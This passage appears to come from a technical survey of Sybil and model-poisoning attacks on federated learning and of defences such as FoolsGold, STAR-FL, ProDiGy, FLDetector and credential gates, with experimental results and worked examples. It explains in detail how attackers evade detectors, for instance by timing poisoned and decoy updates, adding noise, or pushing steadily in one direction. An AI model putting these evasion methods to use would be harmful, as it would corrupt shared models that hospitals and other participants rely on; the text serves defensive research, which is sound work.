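Ten clients with one digit each are an easy case for FoolsGold, because their updates have little in common. The team therefore varied the data in steps, from a single class per client to a random sample of every class. They varied it separately for the honest clients and for five Sybils, which gave 25 combinations for digits and 25 for faces. The attack succeeded on less than 1% of the targeted images in every combination. Even when all clients held similar data, the honest updates differed because of random batches, while the Sybils' updates shared a pattern because of the mislabelled examples.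 *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* also found FoolsGold effective against Sybils with flipped labels.

Mixing clean examples into the Sybils' poisoned data didn't help the attacker either. In the 2018 version, Fung and colleagues gave the Sybils datasets in which only 20% to 80% of the examples were poisoned, and the highest average success rate was 0.3%. Smaller training batches should help Sybils hide because they make updates more random, but the attack had notable success only on product reviews with batches of a single example, where it worked 4.8% of the time.

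In the main runs, FoolsGold used neither the update history nor the importance weights. It compared only the updates from the current round. Those results therefore support the basic idea of comparing updates, along with pardoning, rescaling and the logit, but they don't test the full algorithm. Fung and colleagues tested three components by removing them one at a time:

- **History.** Five Sybils trained on 80% poisoned data in batches of one. The attack got through without the history and failed with it.
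- **Pardoning.** Five Sybils each labelled a different kind of network attack as normal traffic. They failed either way, but without pardoning the model made more mistakes on the targeted classes, because FoolsGold penalised honest clients that held them.
- **The logit.** Without it, the 990 Sybils overwhelmed the ten honest clients.

The tests had at most 50 honest clients, and larger systems may produce more false positives because each added client, whether honest or Sybil, can raise another client's highest similarity but never lower it. Suppose two hospitals serve the same district and have a similarity of 0.7 to each other, while all other similarities are 0.2. Each hospital's weight is 0.3 before rescaling and 0.375 afterwards, which the logit step reduces to 0. FoolsGold would therefore discard both hospitals' updates, and pardoning wouldn't prevent this because their highest similarities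 are equal.

The history is also less useful in a large system, where the server receives updates from each phone so rarely that most totals would contain one update or none. Sybils that leave and rejoin under new names start with an empty history too.

### Ways around FoolsGold

FoolsGold detects Sybils by the similarity of their updates, but a lone attacker has no other Sybils to match. It did worst in the tests with one malicious client, and it sometimes penalised an honest client instead. In one backdoor test by Fung and colleagues, the attack failed, but accuracy fell below 80% because the model had become bad at recognising real 7s.

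The team combined FoolsGold with Multi-Krum, configured for one attacker, and tested the combination against five Sybils and a separate client that tried to replace the whole model with a single large update. Multi-Krum alone did not stop the Sybils, and FoolsGold alone did not stop the single client, but the combination stopped both. However, two unrelated lone attackers would exceed Multi-Krum's setting, and raising it would discard more honest updates when clients have different data.

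Sybils can also coordinate to look different from each other. The disguised updates in the earlier example, (2, 10) and (2, −10), have a cosine similarity of −96/104, or −0.92, so the two Sybils seem to be pushing the model in opposite directions. If FoolsGold ignores the unimportant second parameter, the similarity is 1. An attacker can also disguise a larger group by giving each pair of Sybils its own disguise at right angles to the others.

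On handwritten digits, the disguise worked when FoolsGold weighted all parameters equally. Fung and colleagues found that the attack failed when FoolsGold compared only the most important 10% or less. At 1%, honest clients began to look like Sybils and accuracy fell. Weighting parameters by their size worked about as well as the best cut-off, without having to choose one. But digits are an easy case for this fix, because their black background gives the model many parameters that are plainly unimportant.

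In the most successful attack on FoolsGold, the Sybils run its similarity calculation themselves, using a record of everything they have sent. They send poisoned updates only while their similarity to one another is below a threshold $M$, and otherwise send decoy updates that cancel one another out. A lower threshold makes them harder to detect but leaves fewer rounds for poisoning. If they poison in a quarter of the rounds, it takes four Sybils to match the influence of one honest client.

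With two Sybils attacking the digit model, FoolsGold always caught them when $M$ was above 0.27. At $M = 0.01$ it did not, but according to Fung and colleagues, the attacker would then need at least ten Sybils for every honest client with correct data about the targeted digit. Without FoolsGold, slightly more than one would be enough. The defense therefore makes the attack more expensive, but not by much where accounts are cheap. Against 100 such honest clients, the attacker would need 1,000 Sybils, or $30 to $500 at the account prices quoted earlier. The true number may be higher, because the team measured the similarity of only two Sybils, and a larger group has many more pairs whose updates must stay dissimilar.

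An attacker wouldn't know the right threshold in advance, because it depends on the honest clients and their data. Fung and colleagues suggest making the threshold harder to find by comparing a random selection of parameters or past updates each time.

### Later detectors

Later defences often group updates into clusters, but they differ in which cluster they treat as suspicious. *STAR-FL* (Tabassum and Wu, 2026) compresses each client's output-layer update to two numbers that capture most of the variation, then splits the updates into two clusters. Like FoolsGold, it treats the most similar clients as suspicious, flagging the cluster with the higher average similarity as potentially malicious. It also predicts each client's next update from its past ones and looks for clients that suddenly depart from the prediction.

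To counter attackers that escape detection, the server also counts, for each parameter, how many of the remaining clients' updates would raise it and how many would lower it. If the two counts differ by no more than three or four, the server moves the parameter in the opposite direction to the combined update.

Tabassum and Wu tested this against backdoor attacks on three image datasets, with 20 clients, 30% of them malicious. The table shows how often the model misclassified images containing the trigger in the way the attacker wanted.

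| Defence | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 100% | 77.5% | 52% |
| Median | 77.4% | 66.0% | 34% |
| FoolsGold | 39.5% | 71.3% | 43% |
| STAR-FL | 3.6% | 4.1% | 7% |

FoolsGold did much worse here than in its own evaluation, and worse than the median on the two harder datasets. Several differences could explain this. The attackers held mostly correct data and poisoned only one class, they trained deeper networks for longer between updates, and on the first two datasets they attacked only every third round. Honest clients in those two tests also drew their data from the same source. The comparison doesn't separate these causes, but it shows that FoolsGold doesn't keep its rates below 1% against every targeted attack.

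STAR-FL somewhat reduces accuracy. On CIFAR-10, its model classified 72.6% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 75.0% under FoolsGold and 78.6% without an attack. It also did worse when clients had uneven data. In one such test on Fashion-MNIST, with 30% of clients malicious, the backdoor worked 20% of the time and accuracy fell to 79%.

It is also unclear how much of STAR-FL's protection comes from finding similar clients. With 10% malicious clients, reversing disputed parameters without any clustering limited the backdoor's success rate to 1.3% on Fashion-MNIST and 4.7% on CIFAR-10. Clustering and prediction without the reversal step gave 2.6% and 4.2%. The reversal step assumes that honest clients outnumber attackers, so STAR-FL lacks FoolsGold's main advantage against unlimited Sybils.

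Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar (2025), in *ProDiGy*, combine Krum's assumption with FoolsGold's. An update should be fairly close to most others but not suspiciously close to a few. The server assumes that $f$ of the $N$ clients are attackers and gives client $k$ a score with two parts:

$$s(k) = \frac{1}{\sum_{i=f}^{N-f-1} \delta_{k,i}} \cdot \frac{\sigma_k}{\lVert \mu_k \rVert}$$

Here $\delta_{k,i}$ is the squared distance from client $k$ to its $i$th nearest neighbour. The sum leaves out the farthest $f$ neighbours and the nearest $f-1$, which might be fellow Sybils. The second part is the spread, $\sigma_k$, of the updates from client $k$ and its $f-1$ nearest neighbours, divided by the length of their average, $\mu_k$. The server drops the $f$ clients with the lowest scores and averages the rest, weighted by score.

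In an earlier example, five hospitals submitted 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, four Sybils all submitted 19, and Krum chose 19. ProDiGy gives each Sybil a score of 0 because the four updates in its group are identical. The server drops all four and returns about 2.9, close to the hospitals' average of 3.

ProDiGy did well in tests where colluding attackers all sent the same carefully chosen update. Ergisi and colleagues ran one set of tests on very uneven data from CIFAR-10, with ten clients, three of them malicious. ProDiGy's accuracy was at least 61% under every attack, while each of the other rules, including strengthened versions of Krum and the median, fell below 24% under at least one. In a test on handwritten characters with 100 clients and 30 attackers, ProDiGy reached 87.5% under the same-update attack, and no other rule exceeded 23%.

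ProDiGy has trouble when each attacker reverses its own honest update, because the attackers' data differ and so do their reversed updates. In the test with 100 clients, ProDiGy reached 79% under this attack, while a plain average reached 87%. The method also needs a good estimate of $f$ and an honest majority, which an open service can't guarantee. Ergisi and colleagues leave attacks designed against ProDiGy to future work. An obvious one would add just enough variation to the Sybils' updates to raise their scores.

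*FedLAD* (2025) discards an update if the server could produce it by scaling and adding others, since it then contains no new information. In tests, ten clients held uneven data and 20% to 80% of them flipped labels. FedLAD kept the attack's success low until more than half of the clients were malicious on CIFAR-10 and a collection of news articles, and more than 70% on CIFAR-100. The other defences failed when more than half were malicious, including CONTRA, which combines cosine similarity with a reputation for each client.

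FedLAD's test for repetition looks fragile against Sybils that know about it. The test treats exact copies as redundant, but adding a little random noise to each copy avoids this, because the server can no longer reproduce it exactly by combining the other updates. With millions of parameters, any realistic number of noisy copies could pass. To catch them, the server would need to round or compress the updates first, and then decide how much difference to ignore. FedLAD was also slower than the other methods, taking 63 minutes on CIFAR-10 compared with 49 for CONTRA and 44 for the median.

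Other recent detectors accept the cluster that FoolsGold would flag. *GShield* (2025) treats the largest dense cluster of updates as honest and evaluates later updates by their distance from it. *SRFed* (2026) discards the cluster whose members are least alike. These rules make sense when a few attackers each send unusual updates among many clients with similar data. In the test with 990 Sybils and ten honest clients, the Sybils would form the largest dense cluster.

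### When the server can't see individual updates

All these comparisons require access to each client's update. Many federated systems prevent this access because an update can reveal private information about the data used to compute it. Under secure aggregation, the server can recover only the sum of the clients' updates.

One way to do this is to add masks that cancel out. Suppose three hospitals want to submit 2, 3 and 7. Each pair agrees on a secret number, which one hospital adds to its value and the other subtracts. With secret numbers of 50, 30 and 20, the server might receive 82, −27 and −43. These look like nonsense individually, but they add up to 12, the correct total. The Sybils in the previous example used the same arithmetic to disguise their updates.

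*CQSA* (2026) notes that hiding individual updates also limits the server's ability to detect malicious ones. FoolsGold needs the separate updates to compare them and then weight each one, so Fung and colleagues assume that clients don't use secure aggregation. An operator who adopts FoolsGold has to give up some of the honest clients' privacy to catch Sybils.

Cryptography can reduce this conflict, but it requires more computation. Computers can add encrypted numbers fairly quickly, but robust rules are much harder to run on them, as Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026) explain in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*. A normal program takes different steps depending on which of two numbers is larger, and those steps would reveal something about the hidden numbers. A private version has to do the same work whatever the values are, so even a simple comparison takes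 a lot of computation, and sorting thousands of values to find a median requires many comparisons.

Cosine similarity is more manageable because it consists mostly of multiplication and addition. *Efficient Byzantine-Robust Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Dimension Compression* (2025) splits the calculation between two servers so that neither sees a client's update. In a simplified example, a client with the update (2, 1) adds a mask of (5, −3) and sends the result, (7, −2), to one server, while the other server has only the mask. To compare the update with a reference of (1, 1), each server multiplies its numbers by the matching numbers in the reference and adds the products, which gives 5 and 2. The difference is 3, the same result as the original update would give. A similar protocol finds the update's length, the remaining value needed for the cosine similarity. The servers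 could recover the update if they shared the masked update and the mask with each other.

This protocol compares each client with one reference that the server trusts, whereas FoolsGold compares clients with one another, which takes far more work. With 1,000 clients, FoolsGold needs 499,500 comparisons instead of 1,000, and both updates in each comparison have to stay hidden. The similarities can also reveal private information, such as which two hospitals have similar patients.

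*SRFed* uses a form of encryption that lets the server learn only how far each layer of a client's model points in the direction of the global model. The server clusters clients by these numbers and discards the least similar cluster, so it could keep a tight group of Sybils. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) describes two other systems, PEAR and FedGT. PEAR computes similarity on encrypted updates and uses it to weight them. FedGT borrows from group testing, in which a server checks the totals of several overlapping groups. If two groups look poisoned and only one client belongs to both, that client is the likely attacker. Sybils spread across every group would make this much harder, and smaller groups reveal more about each member.

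Lesaignoux and colleagues address a dishonest server instead. Their server sees all the updates but must publish a mathematical proof that it filtered and combined them by the agreed rule. The proof hides which clients the server rejected and how many. Hiding this could also help against adaptive Sybils, which would otherwise learn how close they can get to the limit. But the rule compares each update with the sum of all updates and removes those that disagree, so it relies on an honest majority. If Sybils determined the sum, the proof could still be valid, because it shows only that the server applied the rule correctly.

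A server can also avoid looking at individual updates. In *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025), clients test the combined model on their own data and report how well it performs. The server uses these reports to adjust the reputations of the clients that took part in the previous round, then picks those with the best reputations for the next one. This works with secure aggregation because the server evaluates only the combined model. However, an adversary with many accounts can send false reports that rate a poisoned model highly or a good one poorly.

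## Sybils that vary their behaviour, and the limits of detection

FoolsGold and similar defences look for clients whose updates are too much alike. An adversary can respond by giving each Sybil a different update. But the updates still need something in common to move the model in a chosen direction, so the more they vary, the less they move it that way.

### What variety costs the attacker

Suppose a server limits every update to length 1 and rejects any two clients whose updates have a cosine similarity above $m$. If $s$ Sybils send updates $u_1, \dots, u_s$, the length of their combined push satisfies

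$$\Big\lVert \sum_i u_i \Big\rVert^2 = \sum_i \lVert u_i \rVert^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} u_i \cdot u_j \;\le\; s + s(s-1)m.$$

If each Sybil sends an update of length 1, a hundred identical Sybils can push with a combined length of 100. If the similarity between any two must stay below 0.25, the combined length can reach at most about 51, and if it must stay below 0.01, about 14. For a large group of $s$ Sybils with similarity limited to $m$, the maximum is close to $s\sqrt{m}$, so staying below 0.01 takes roughly ten times as many Sybils as an identical group would need for the same push.

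In the earlier example of norm clipping, 1,000 honest clients each sent an update of length 1, of which 0.2 pointed towards a better model, and 200 identical Sybils could stop all progress. If the remaining parts of the honest updates are unrelated to each other, two honest updates have a similarity of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. To keep the Sybils' updates no more alike than that, an attacker would need about 990 accounts instead of 200. This makes the attack much harder where accounts are scarce, but at 50 cents each the extra accounts cost less than $400.

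The limit applies to a single round, so sybils can still do a lot of damage if they push the model weakly in the same direction for hundreds of rounds.

### Small pushes that add up

MPAF (2022) was the first model poisoning attack based on fake clients. Its clients pull the model towards a randomly initialised one. Cao and Gong reported that 10% fake clients cut accuracy by 32% on Purchase, a dataset of shopping records, even though the server used a trimmed mean and knew how many clients were fake. They also tried sending random noise and reversing the model's latest change, but neither had much effect against the trimmed mean, probably because the fake updates from different rounds cancelled out.

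Xie and colleagues found that MPAF partly shares this weakness. More than 35% of the parameters in a fake update changed sign from one round to the next. Their own attack, PoisonedFL, first posted in 2024, pushes the model in one randomly chosen direction throughout training. A model becomes useless if it moves far enough in a random direction, so the attacker needs no training data and doesn't have to know which defence the server uses. The attacker can see from the global model whether the fakes are having an effect, and makes the fake updates smaller if the server seems to be filtering them out.

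The tests had 1,200 genuine clients and 240 fake ones, so a sixth of all clients were fake. The server used a random 10% of clients in each round. The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 images that the final model misclassified. Random guessing would misclassify 90%. Among the defences, FLAME was designed against backdoors, FLCert trains several models on different groups of clients and takes a vote, and FLTrust compares clients' updates with one that the server computes from trusted data.

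| Defence | No attack | MPAF | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 34.2% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 34.8% | 34.8% | 90.0% |
| Median | 34.5% | 61.0% | 90.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 34.7% | 67.7% | 90.0% |
| Norm clipping | 35.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| FLAME | 37.5% | 37.0% | 80.1% |
| FLCert | 37.9% | 61.6% | 90.0% |
| FLTrust | 34.8% | 34.0% | 88.8% |
| FLDetector | 34.5% | 34.5% | 90.0% |

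PoisonedFL raised the error rate under all eight defences on all five datasets. Counting plain averaging as a ninth method, the model did little or no better than guessing in 29 of the 45 combinations of method and dataset. The smallest effect was on Purchase under FLAME, where the error rate rose from 12% to 28%. On CIFAR-10, fake clients equal to 5% of the number of genuine clients were enough to break every defence except Multi-Krum and FLAME.

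Xie and colleagues also built detectors specifically for PoisonedFL. One flagged clients that rarely changed the direction in which they pushed each parameter, and it failed once the fakes varied about 8% of those directions at random. Another flagged updates that were too similar to each other, and it was given the number of fakes. It failed when the random part of each fake update was about 1.2 times as large as the shared part, and the attack still reduced the model's accuracy to that of random guessing. Two updates with that much independent variation have a cosine similarity of about 0.41. If the server also limited the length of updates, the shared part of each fake update would shrink by only about a third.

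### Consistency over time

*FLDetector* (2022) looks for clients whose updates don't follow from one another. An honest client trains on the same data each time, so the server should be able to predict its next update from its last one and from how the global model has changed since. The prediction for client $i$ is

$$\hat{g}_i^{\,t} = g_i^{\,t-1} + H^t\,(w_t - w_{t-1}),$$

where $w_t$ is the current global model and $H^t$ estimates, from recent rounds, how updates change as the model moves. Suppose a client's last update was 4 for some parameter, and the second term is −1. The server predicts 3. An honest client that sends 3.2 is off by 0.2, while an attacker that sends −6 is off by 9. The server averages these errors over several rounds and checks whether the clients fall into separate groups. If they do, it removes the group with the larger errors and restarts training.

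FLDetector worked well against MPAF, which had no noticeable effect on any of the five datasets in the tests by Xie and colleagues. PoisonedFL, however, raised the error rate to at least 90% on all five. Its fake clients keep pushing the model in the same direction, so each update is easy to predict from the last. FLDetector can miss them because it measures whether a client's updates are consistent, not whether they are harmful.

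Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, found that FLDetector's accuracy also depends heavily on the data. It made no mistakes on handwritten digits or pictures of clothing, but it missed every attacker on FEMNIST, which contains characters handwritten by thousands of people. Honest updates differ more on FEMNIST, so harmful ones are harder to detect. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) also found FLDetector inaccurate in many cases and gave the same explanation.

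Khan and colleagues then tested an attack that stays close to FLDetector's predictions. In all but one of their tests, some attackers stayed in the system, and the server removed many honest clients. They also consider FLDetector unsuitable for large systems of phones, because each phone takes part in few rounds, so the server has too little history to predict from.

### Attackers that never communicate

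PoisonedFL's fakes share one plan. In *XFED*, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) asked whether attackers need to coordinate. In their scenario, the same malware infects many real devices. Each device computes an honest update from its owner's data, then distorts it to work against learning, without contacting the others. The updates differ because the owners' data differ, and a defender has no messages between attackers to intercept.

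These attackers are compromised clients rather than Sybils in the narrow sense, so an identity check would correctly accept all of them. The results still matter for Sybil detection because they show how much damage attackers can do together without copying one another.

Mouri and colleagues made 20% of clients malicious and also retested PoisonedFL. The table shows by how many percentage points each attack lowered accuracy on handwritten digits.

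| Defence | PoisonedFL, original tests | PoisonedFL, 2026 retest | XFED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 87.9 | 83.6 | 81.4 |
| Multi-Krum | 73.2 | 4.7 | 12.5 |
| Median | 81.8 | 8.3 | 12.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 86.6 | 14.0 | 15.2 |
| FLAME | 85.7 | 3.6 | 79.2 |
| FoolsGold | not tested | 3.4 | 36.1 |
| FLTrust | 85.2 | 7.2 | 7.4 |

XFED did severe damage under FLAME and considerable damage under FoolsGold, but much less under the median or Multi-Krum. FLTrust was the most robust defence across the datasets. A larger test on handwritten characters used 50,000 clients, with 500 taking part in each round. There, XFED reduced accuracy by 68 points under FLAME, 14 under the median and less than 2 under FLTrust.

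The two sets of results for PoisonedFL are hard to reconcile. Under FLAME, the attack reduced the model to guessing in the original tests but caused a loss of under 4 points in the retest. The similarity of the clients' data is unlikely to be the main reason. Clients in the retest held similar data, which makes many attacks harder to hide, but when Xie and colleagues varied the similarity on CIFAR-10, PoisonedFL reduced the model to guessing throughout. The length of training may matter more, because PoisonedFL's effect builds up over time. The original digit model trained for well over 1,000 rounds, while the retests on clothing and CIFAR-10 lasted only about 250. Given the retest, it is unsafe to assume that PoisonedFL breaks these defences in every system.

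Mouri and colleagues also overstate XFED's lead when they say it beats all other attacks by wide margins in almost all cases. Against the median defence on CIFAR-10, for instance, PoisonedFL lowered accuracy by 38 points and XFED by 26.

### Are the attacker's numbers realistic?

In all these tests, the attacker has about a fifth as many clients as there are honest ones, or a fifth of the total. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that nobody could hijack so many devices in a large system, so they tested shares they consider realistic. With plain averaging, data poisoning by 0.1% of clients lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 86.6% to 85.1%. Model poisoning by 0.01% of clients lowered it to 82.9%, and lowered accuracy on FEMNIST from 83.4% to 73.4%. They call plain averaging highly robust, although a ten-point loss seems serious when the attacker controls only one client in 10,000. Existing robust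 rules did better, losing less than 1% in most settings even when 1% of clients were malicious.

Khan and colleagues reviewed 50 papers on defences and found unrealistic tests in these too. About 30% used only MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, and about half gave all clients similar data. Both choices make a defence look better than it is. With 20% of clients malicious, a trimmed mean lost less than 1% accuracy on MNIST but up to 50% on CIFAR-10. Only 24% of the papers tested systems made up of many personal devices, where the danger of attacks may be overstated. In a test with text from 342,477 users of the programming site Stack Overflow, a strong attack had no effect on plain averaging when fewer than 2% of clients were malicious.

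Two per cent of those users is about 6,850 accounts. Hijacking that many phones running one particular app would be hard, but opening that many accounts would cost about $200 to $3,400 at the prices quoted earlier, if the service checked nothing else. Cao and Gong add that security depends on the worst case. An attacker whose client is selected near the end of training can do lasting damage, because few rounds remain to repair it.

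Xie and colleagues accept that their attack is harder to use against a small group of verified institutions, and Mouri and colleagues expect that client verification would expose many fake identities. So the disagreement is largely about how well a service checks new participants.

### The statistical limit

Attackers have evaded one detector after another. A better detector might still catch them, but how well it can work depends on how much Sybils differ from honest participants. *FedRecover* (2022) describes detection as sorting clients into two classes by some statistical difference between them. No method can do this well if the difference is small.

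Let $P$ be the probability distribution of what a Sybil submits, and $Q$ the distribution for an honest participant. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference in the probability that they give to any set $A$ of possible submissions:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \max_A |P(A) - Q(A)| = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|$$

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. A test flags the submissions in some set $A$, so it misses Sybils at a rate of $1 - P(A)$ and wrongly flags honest participants at a rate of $Q(A)$. The two rates add up to

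$$1 - P(A) + Q(A) = 1 - \big(P(A) - Q(A)\big) \;\ge\; 1 - \mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

A test that decides partly at random is a mixture of such tests, so the same limit applies.

As an example, suppose a service can see only how active each account is:

| Activity | Honest accounts | Sybils |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 70% | 40% |
| Medium | 20% | 30% |
| High | 10% | 30% |

The distance is half of (0.3 + 0.1 + 0.2), which is 0.3, so the two error rates must add up to at least 70%. Flagging medium and high activity reaches this limit, with 40% of Sybils missed and 30% of honest accounts wrongly flagged. Flagging only high activity cuts the wrong flags to 10% but misses 70% of Sybils. A more sophisticated algorithm can't bring the total below 70% with the same evidence, so the service would need to observe something else to do better.

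### Evidence from many accounts at once

Relationships between accounts can provide further useful evidence. Suppose honest users vote for one of two products each day, independently choosing each with probability one half. Two Sybils also vote for each product half the time, but they always vote the same way. Either Sybil alone looks exactly like an honest user, so the distance for a single account is 0. Over ten days, however, two honest users have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of agreeing every time, so the distance for the pair is above 0.999.

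But an operator with 100,000 honest accounts has about 5 billion honest pairs to compare. After ten days, nearly 5 million of them would match by chance. After 40 days, the expected number is about 0.005. Joint evidence is therefore powerful, but an operator searching for it among many accounts needs a long record.

The total variation distance also limits what Sybils can achieve. For any result on a scale from 0 to 1, such as the share of a group's votes that go to one product, the average for a group of Sybils can differ from the average for an equally large honest group by at most the distance between the two groups' behaviour. If the Sybils were perfectly indistinguishable from a random group of honest users, they would on average give no product a larger share of their votes than those users do.

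An intermediate case shows why looking at the whole group helps. Suppose 1,000 Sybils independently vote for a product 55% of the time, and honest users do so 50% of the time. For one account and one vote, the distance is 0.05, so the error rates add up to at least 95%. For all 1,000 votes together, the distance is about 0.89, and the error rates can add up to as little as 11%.

To use this, the operator has to know which 1,000 accounts belong together and how honest accounts would have voted. Sybils can also copy a real minority instead of the average user. Suppose 5,000 of 100,000 honest users are loyal fans who always vote for one product. If 1,000 Sybils vote exactly like the fans, they raise the fans' share of all accounts from 5% to 5.9%. Because the two groups' votes look the same, any rule based only on votes that removes most of the Sybils will also remove most of the fans.

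### When most accounts are honest

When Sybils are rare, even an accurate test can produce mostly wrong accusations, as in the earlier example of one attacker among 10,000 cars. Suppose a service has 100,000 honest accounts and 1,000 Sybils, and its test catches 95% of Sybils but wrongly flags 1% of honest accounts. The test would flag 950 Sybils and 1,000 honest accounts, so just over half of the flagged accounts would be honest.

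| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sybils | 950 | 50 |
| Honest accounts | 1,000 | 99,000 |

Of the 1,950 flagged accounts, 51% are honest. In a typical federated learning experiment, 20% of clients are malicious. Among 1,000 such clients, the same test would flag 190 attackers and 8 honest clients, so 96% of its flags would be right. A detector's results in such an experiment can't be assumed to hold for a service where Sybils make up 1% of accounts.

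The service can flag fewer honest accounts by setting a stricter threshold. *Kick Bad Guys Out!* (2023) measures how far each client's model is from the previous global model, and flags clients whose distance is more than $\lambda$ standard deviations above the average. If the distances follow a bell curve, the probability of flagging an honest client is at most

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\lambda}\,e^{-\lambda^2/2}.$$

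This bound is 2.7% for $\lambda = 2$ and 0.15% for $\lambda = 3$. The stricter threshold therefore flags at most about 150 of the 100,000 honest accounts, but it misses more Sybils. The formula also assumes that all honest clients follow the same normal distribution, whereas a hospital may be far from the average in every round because its patients are unusual.

If a second test had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, about 900 Sybils and only 10 honest accounts would fail both. But if both tests react to shared internet addresses, the same honest people may fail both.

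### Who is wrongly flagged

Some honest participants look like Sybils because they have a lot in common. Two hospitals in one district may send similar updates, and neighbours may report the same power cut within a minute. Family members may share a tablet, and students may use the same computer room, so their accounts share a device or an internet address. Detectors use these same similarities to identify coordinated accounts.

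Detectors that look for outliers can also flag honest clients whose data is poor. *Long-Short History of Gradients is All You Need* (2022) calls clients "unreliable" if they are honest but have some low-quality data, such as blurred pictures, which can make their updates look malicious. The paper warns against simply excluding them, because they may hold examples of classes that few other clients have. In the earlier digit experiment, for example, only one honest client had 1s.

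An overall false-positive rate doesn't show how the errors are distributed among users. If the 1,000 wrong flags in the example were spread evenly, the system would exclude 1% of each group. If they all fell on 2,000 people who use shared library computers, it would exclude half of that group, and the overall rate would still be 1%.

*Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) reports that existing detectors often misclassify honest clients, especially when targeted and untargeted attacks happen together. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients* reports that a method called FLForensics flagged no honest clients as malicious on CIFAR-10. A simpler version, which relied only on the input that the poisoned model got wrong, flagged more than 10% of honest clients, or at least eight of them.

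Only two of the 50 papers that Khan and colleagues reviewed measured how well the model worked for each client, but overall accuracy can hide a serious loss. If one scan in 200 shows a rare disease and the model stops recognising it, accuracy falls by only half a percentage point.

### Lower weights, review and appeal

A service can reduce the weight of flagged accounts instead of excluding them. If it gives each flagged account in the example a tenth of its normal weight, the Sybils' share of the total weight falls from 1% to 0.15%. Excluding the flagged accounts would reduce that share to 0.05%, but would also exclude 1,000 honest people. *Long-Short History* similarly recommends that servers treat unreliable clients separately from malicious ones and keep using the unreliable clients' data. Lower weights still do some harm, since a model will learn slowly about a rare disease if the only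 hospital that treats it has a tenth of its normal weight.

Human review works best where staff can see what an account has done. The estimates for SybilRank at Tuenti imply that staff could check about 350 accounts an hour, so 1,950 flagged accounts would take less than six hours. In federated learning, a reviewer sees only a long list of numbers, and asking for the data behind them would defeat the system's purpose. The reviewer could instead check whether the client is a real organisation or device, but this would not catch a real participant that sends poisoned updates.

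An appeal lets people supply evidence that the detector didn't have. Two hospitals with similar updates can show that they are separate organisations, and a family can explain why four accounts use one tablet. But people can appeal only if the service tells them it has flagged them, and many won't bother. If half of the 1,000 flagged honest users appeal and the service restores everyone who does, the other 500 remain penalised. The adversary can also learn from these notices which Sybils the detector has caught, so the service may want to explain how to appeal without revealing exactly what triggered the flag.

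## Combining identity checks, behavioural checks and trusted data

Most studies test identity checks and behavioural checks separately. In *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026), Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar tested both on the same medical task, which makes it easier to see where each fails.

### Seven defences on one task

The task was to predict which patients would die in hospital, using seven facts such as age, sex and number of diagnoses. The team split 546,028 admissions from MIMIC-IV, a research database, among ten simulated hospitals. About 2% of the admissions ended in death. The team deliberately varied the hospitals' sizes and death rates. In one split, the smallest hospital had 8,653 admissions and the largest 105,576, and death rates ranged from 0.11% to 10.5%.

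The main attack tests ran for 50 rounds. At round 10, either 2, 5, 10 or 15 Sybils joined, making up 17%, 33%, 50% or 60% of participants. The team tried three attacks:

- **Identical Sybils** all sent the same list of random numbers.
- **Perturbed Sybils** each added their own random noise to that list.
- **Label-flipping Sybils** trained normally on 5,000 real records, but with deaths marked as survivals and survivals as deaths.

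The score is the probability that the model gives a random patient who died a higher risk than a random survivor. Guessing scores 0.5, and a score near 0 means the model ranks patients almost exactly backwards. Without an attack, plain averaging scored about 0.87 and the median 0.89. The table shows the scores under label flipping.

| Defence | 5 Sybils (33%) | 10 Sybils (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.741 | 0.250 |
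| Median | 0.883 | 0.186 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.879 | 0.191 |
| Krum | 0.889 | 0.113 |
| Norm clipping | 0.737 | 0.202 |
| FoolsGold | 0.893 | 0.892 |
| Credential gate, then plain average | 0.872 | 0.873 |

The median, trimmed mean and Krum worked with five Sybils but failed with ten, because they rely on an honest majority and ten hospitals are not a majority against ten Sybils. Krum's model scored 0.113. Reversing its predictions would give 0.887, about as good as an honest model, so Krum had picked a model that had learned the flipped labels well. Norm clipping did little even against five Sybils, because label flipping produces updates of ordinary length.

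FoolsGold, which gives less weight to clients with similar updates, caught the label-flipping Sybils because they all trained towards the same reversed labels. Sybils can avoid this by adding noise to their updates. If each adds its own noise, $\sigma$ times as strong as the update they share, the expected cosine similarity between two Sybils' updates is $1/(1+\sigma^2)$. The next table shows the results for ten Sybils at different noise levels.

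| Noise $\sigma$ | Similarity between Sybils | Median | Krum | FoolsGold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.500 | below 0.5 | 0.888 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.500 | 0.893 | 0.893 |
| 0.3 | 0.92 | 0.500 | 0.896 | 0.893 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.792 | 0.897 | failed |

At $\sigma = 1$, the Sybils were less alike than the honest hospitals, whose updates shared medical patterns, so FoolsGold penalised the hospitals. Just five such Sybils raised their share of the total weight from about a third in round 10 to all of it by round 26, and the score fell to 0.464. Krum did well here because the noisy Sybils were far from one another. No single noise level defeated every rule, so an attacker benefits from knowing which rule the server uses.

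These perturbed Sybils sent far larger updates than honest clients did, so a server that also clipped updates might have limited the damage. The team also left out FoolsGold's optional weighting of important parameters.

### What the credential gate stops

The credential gate checks who sent an update, but not what the update contains. An issuer, such as a licensing board, checks a hospital's documents and signs a digital credential for it. In each round, the hospital records a hash of its update on a shared ledger, where a program accepts entries only from authorised hospitals. The server then uses only updates that match an accepted entry.

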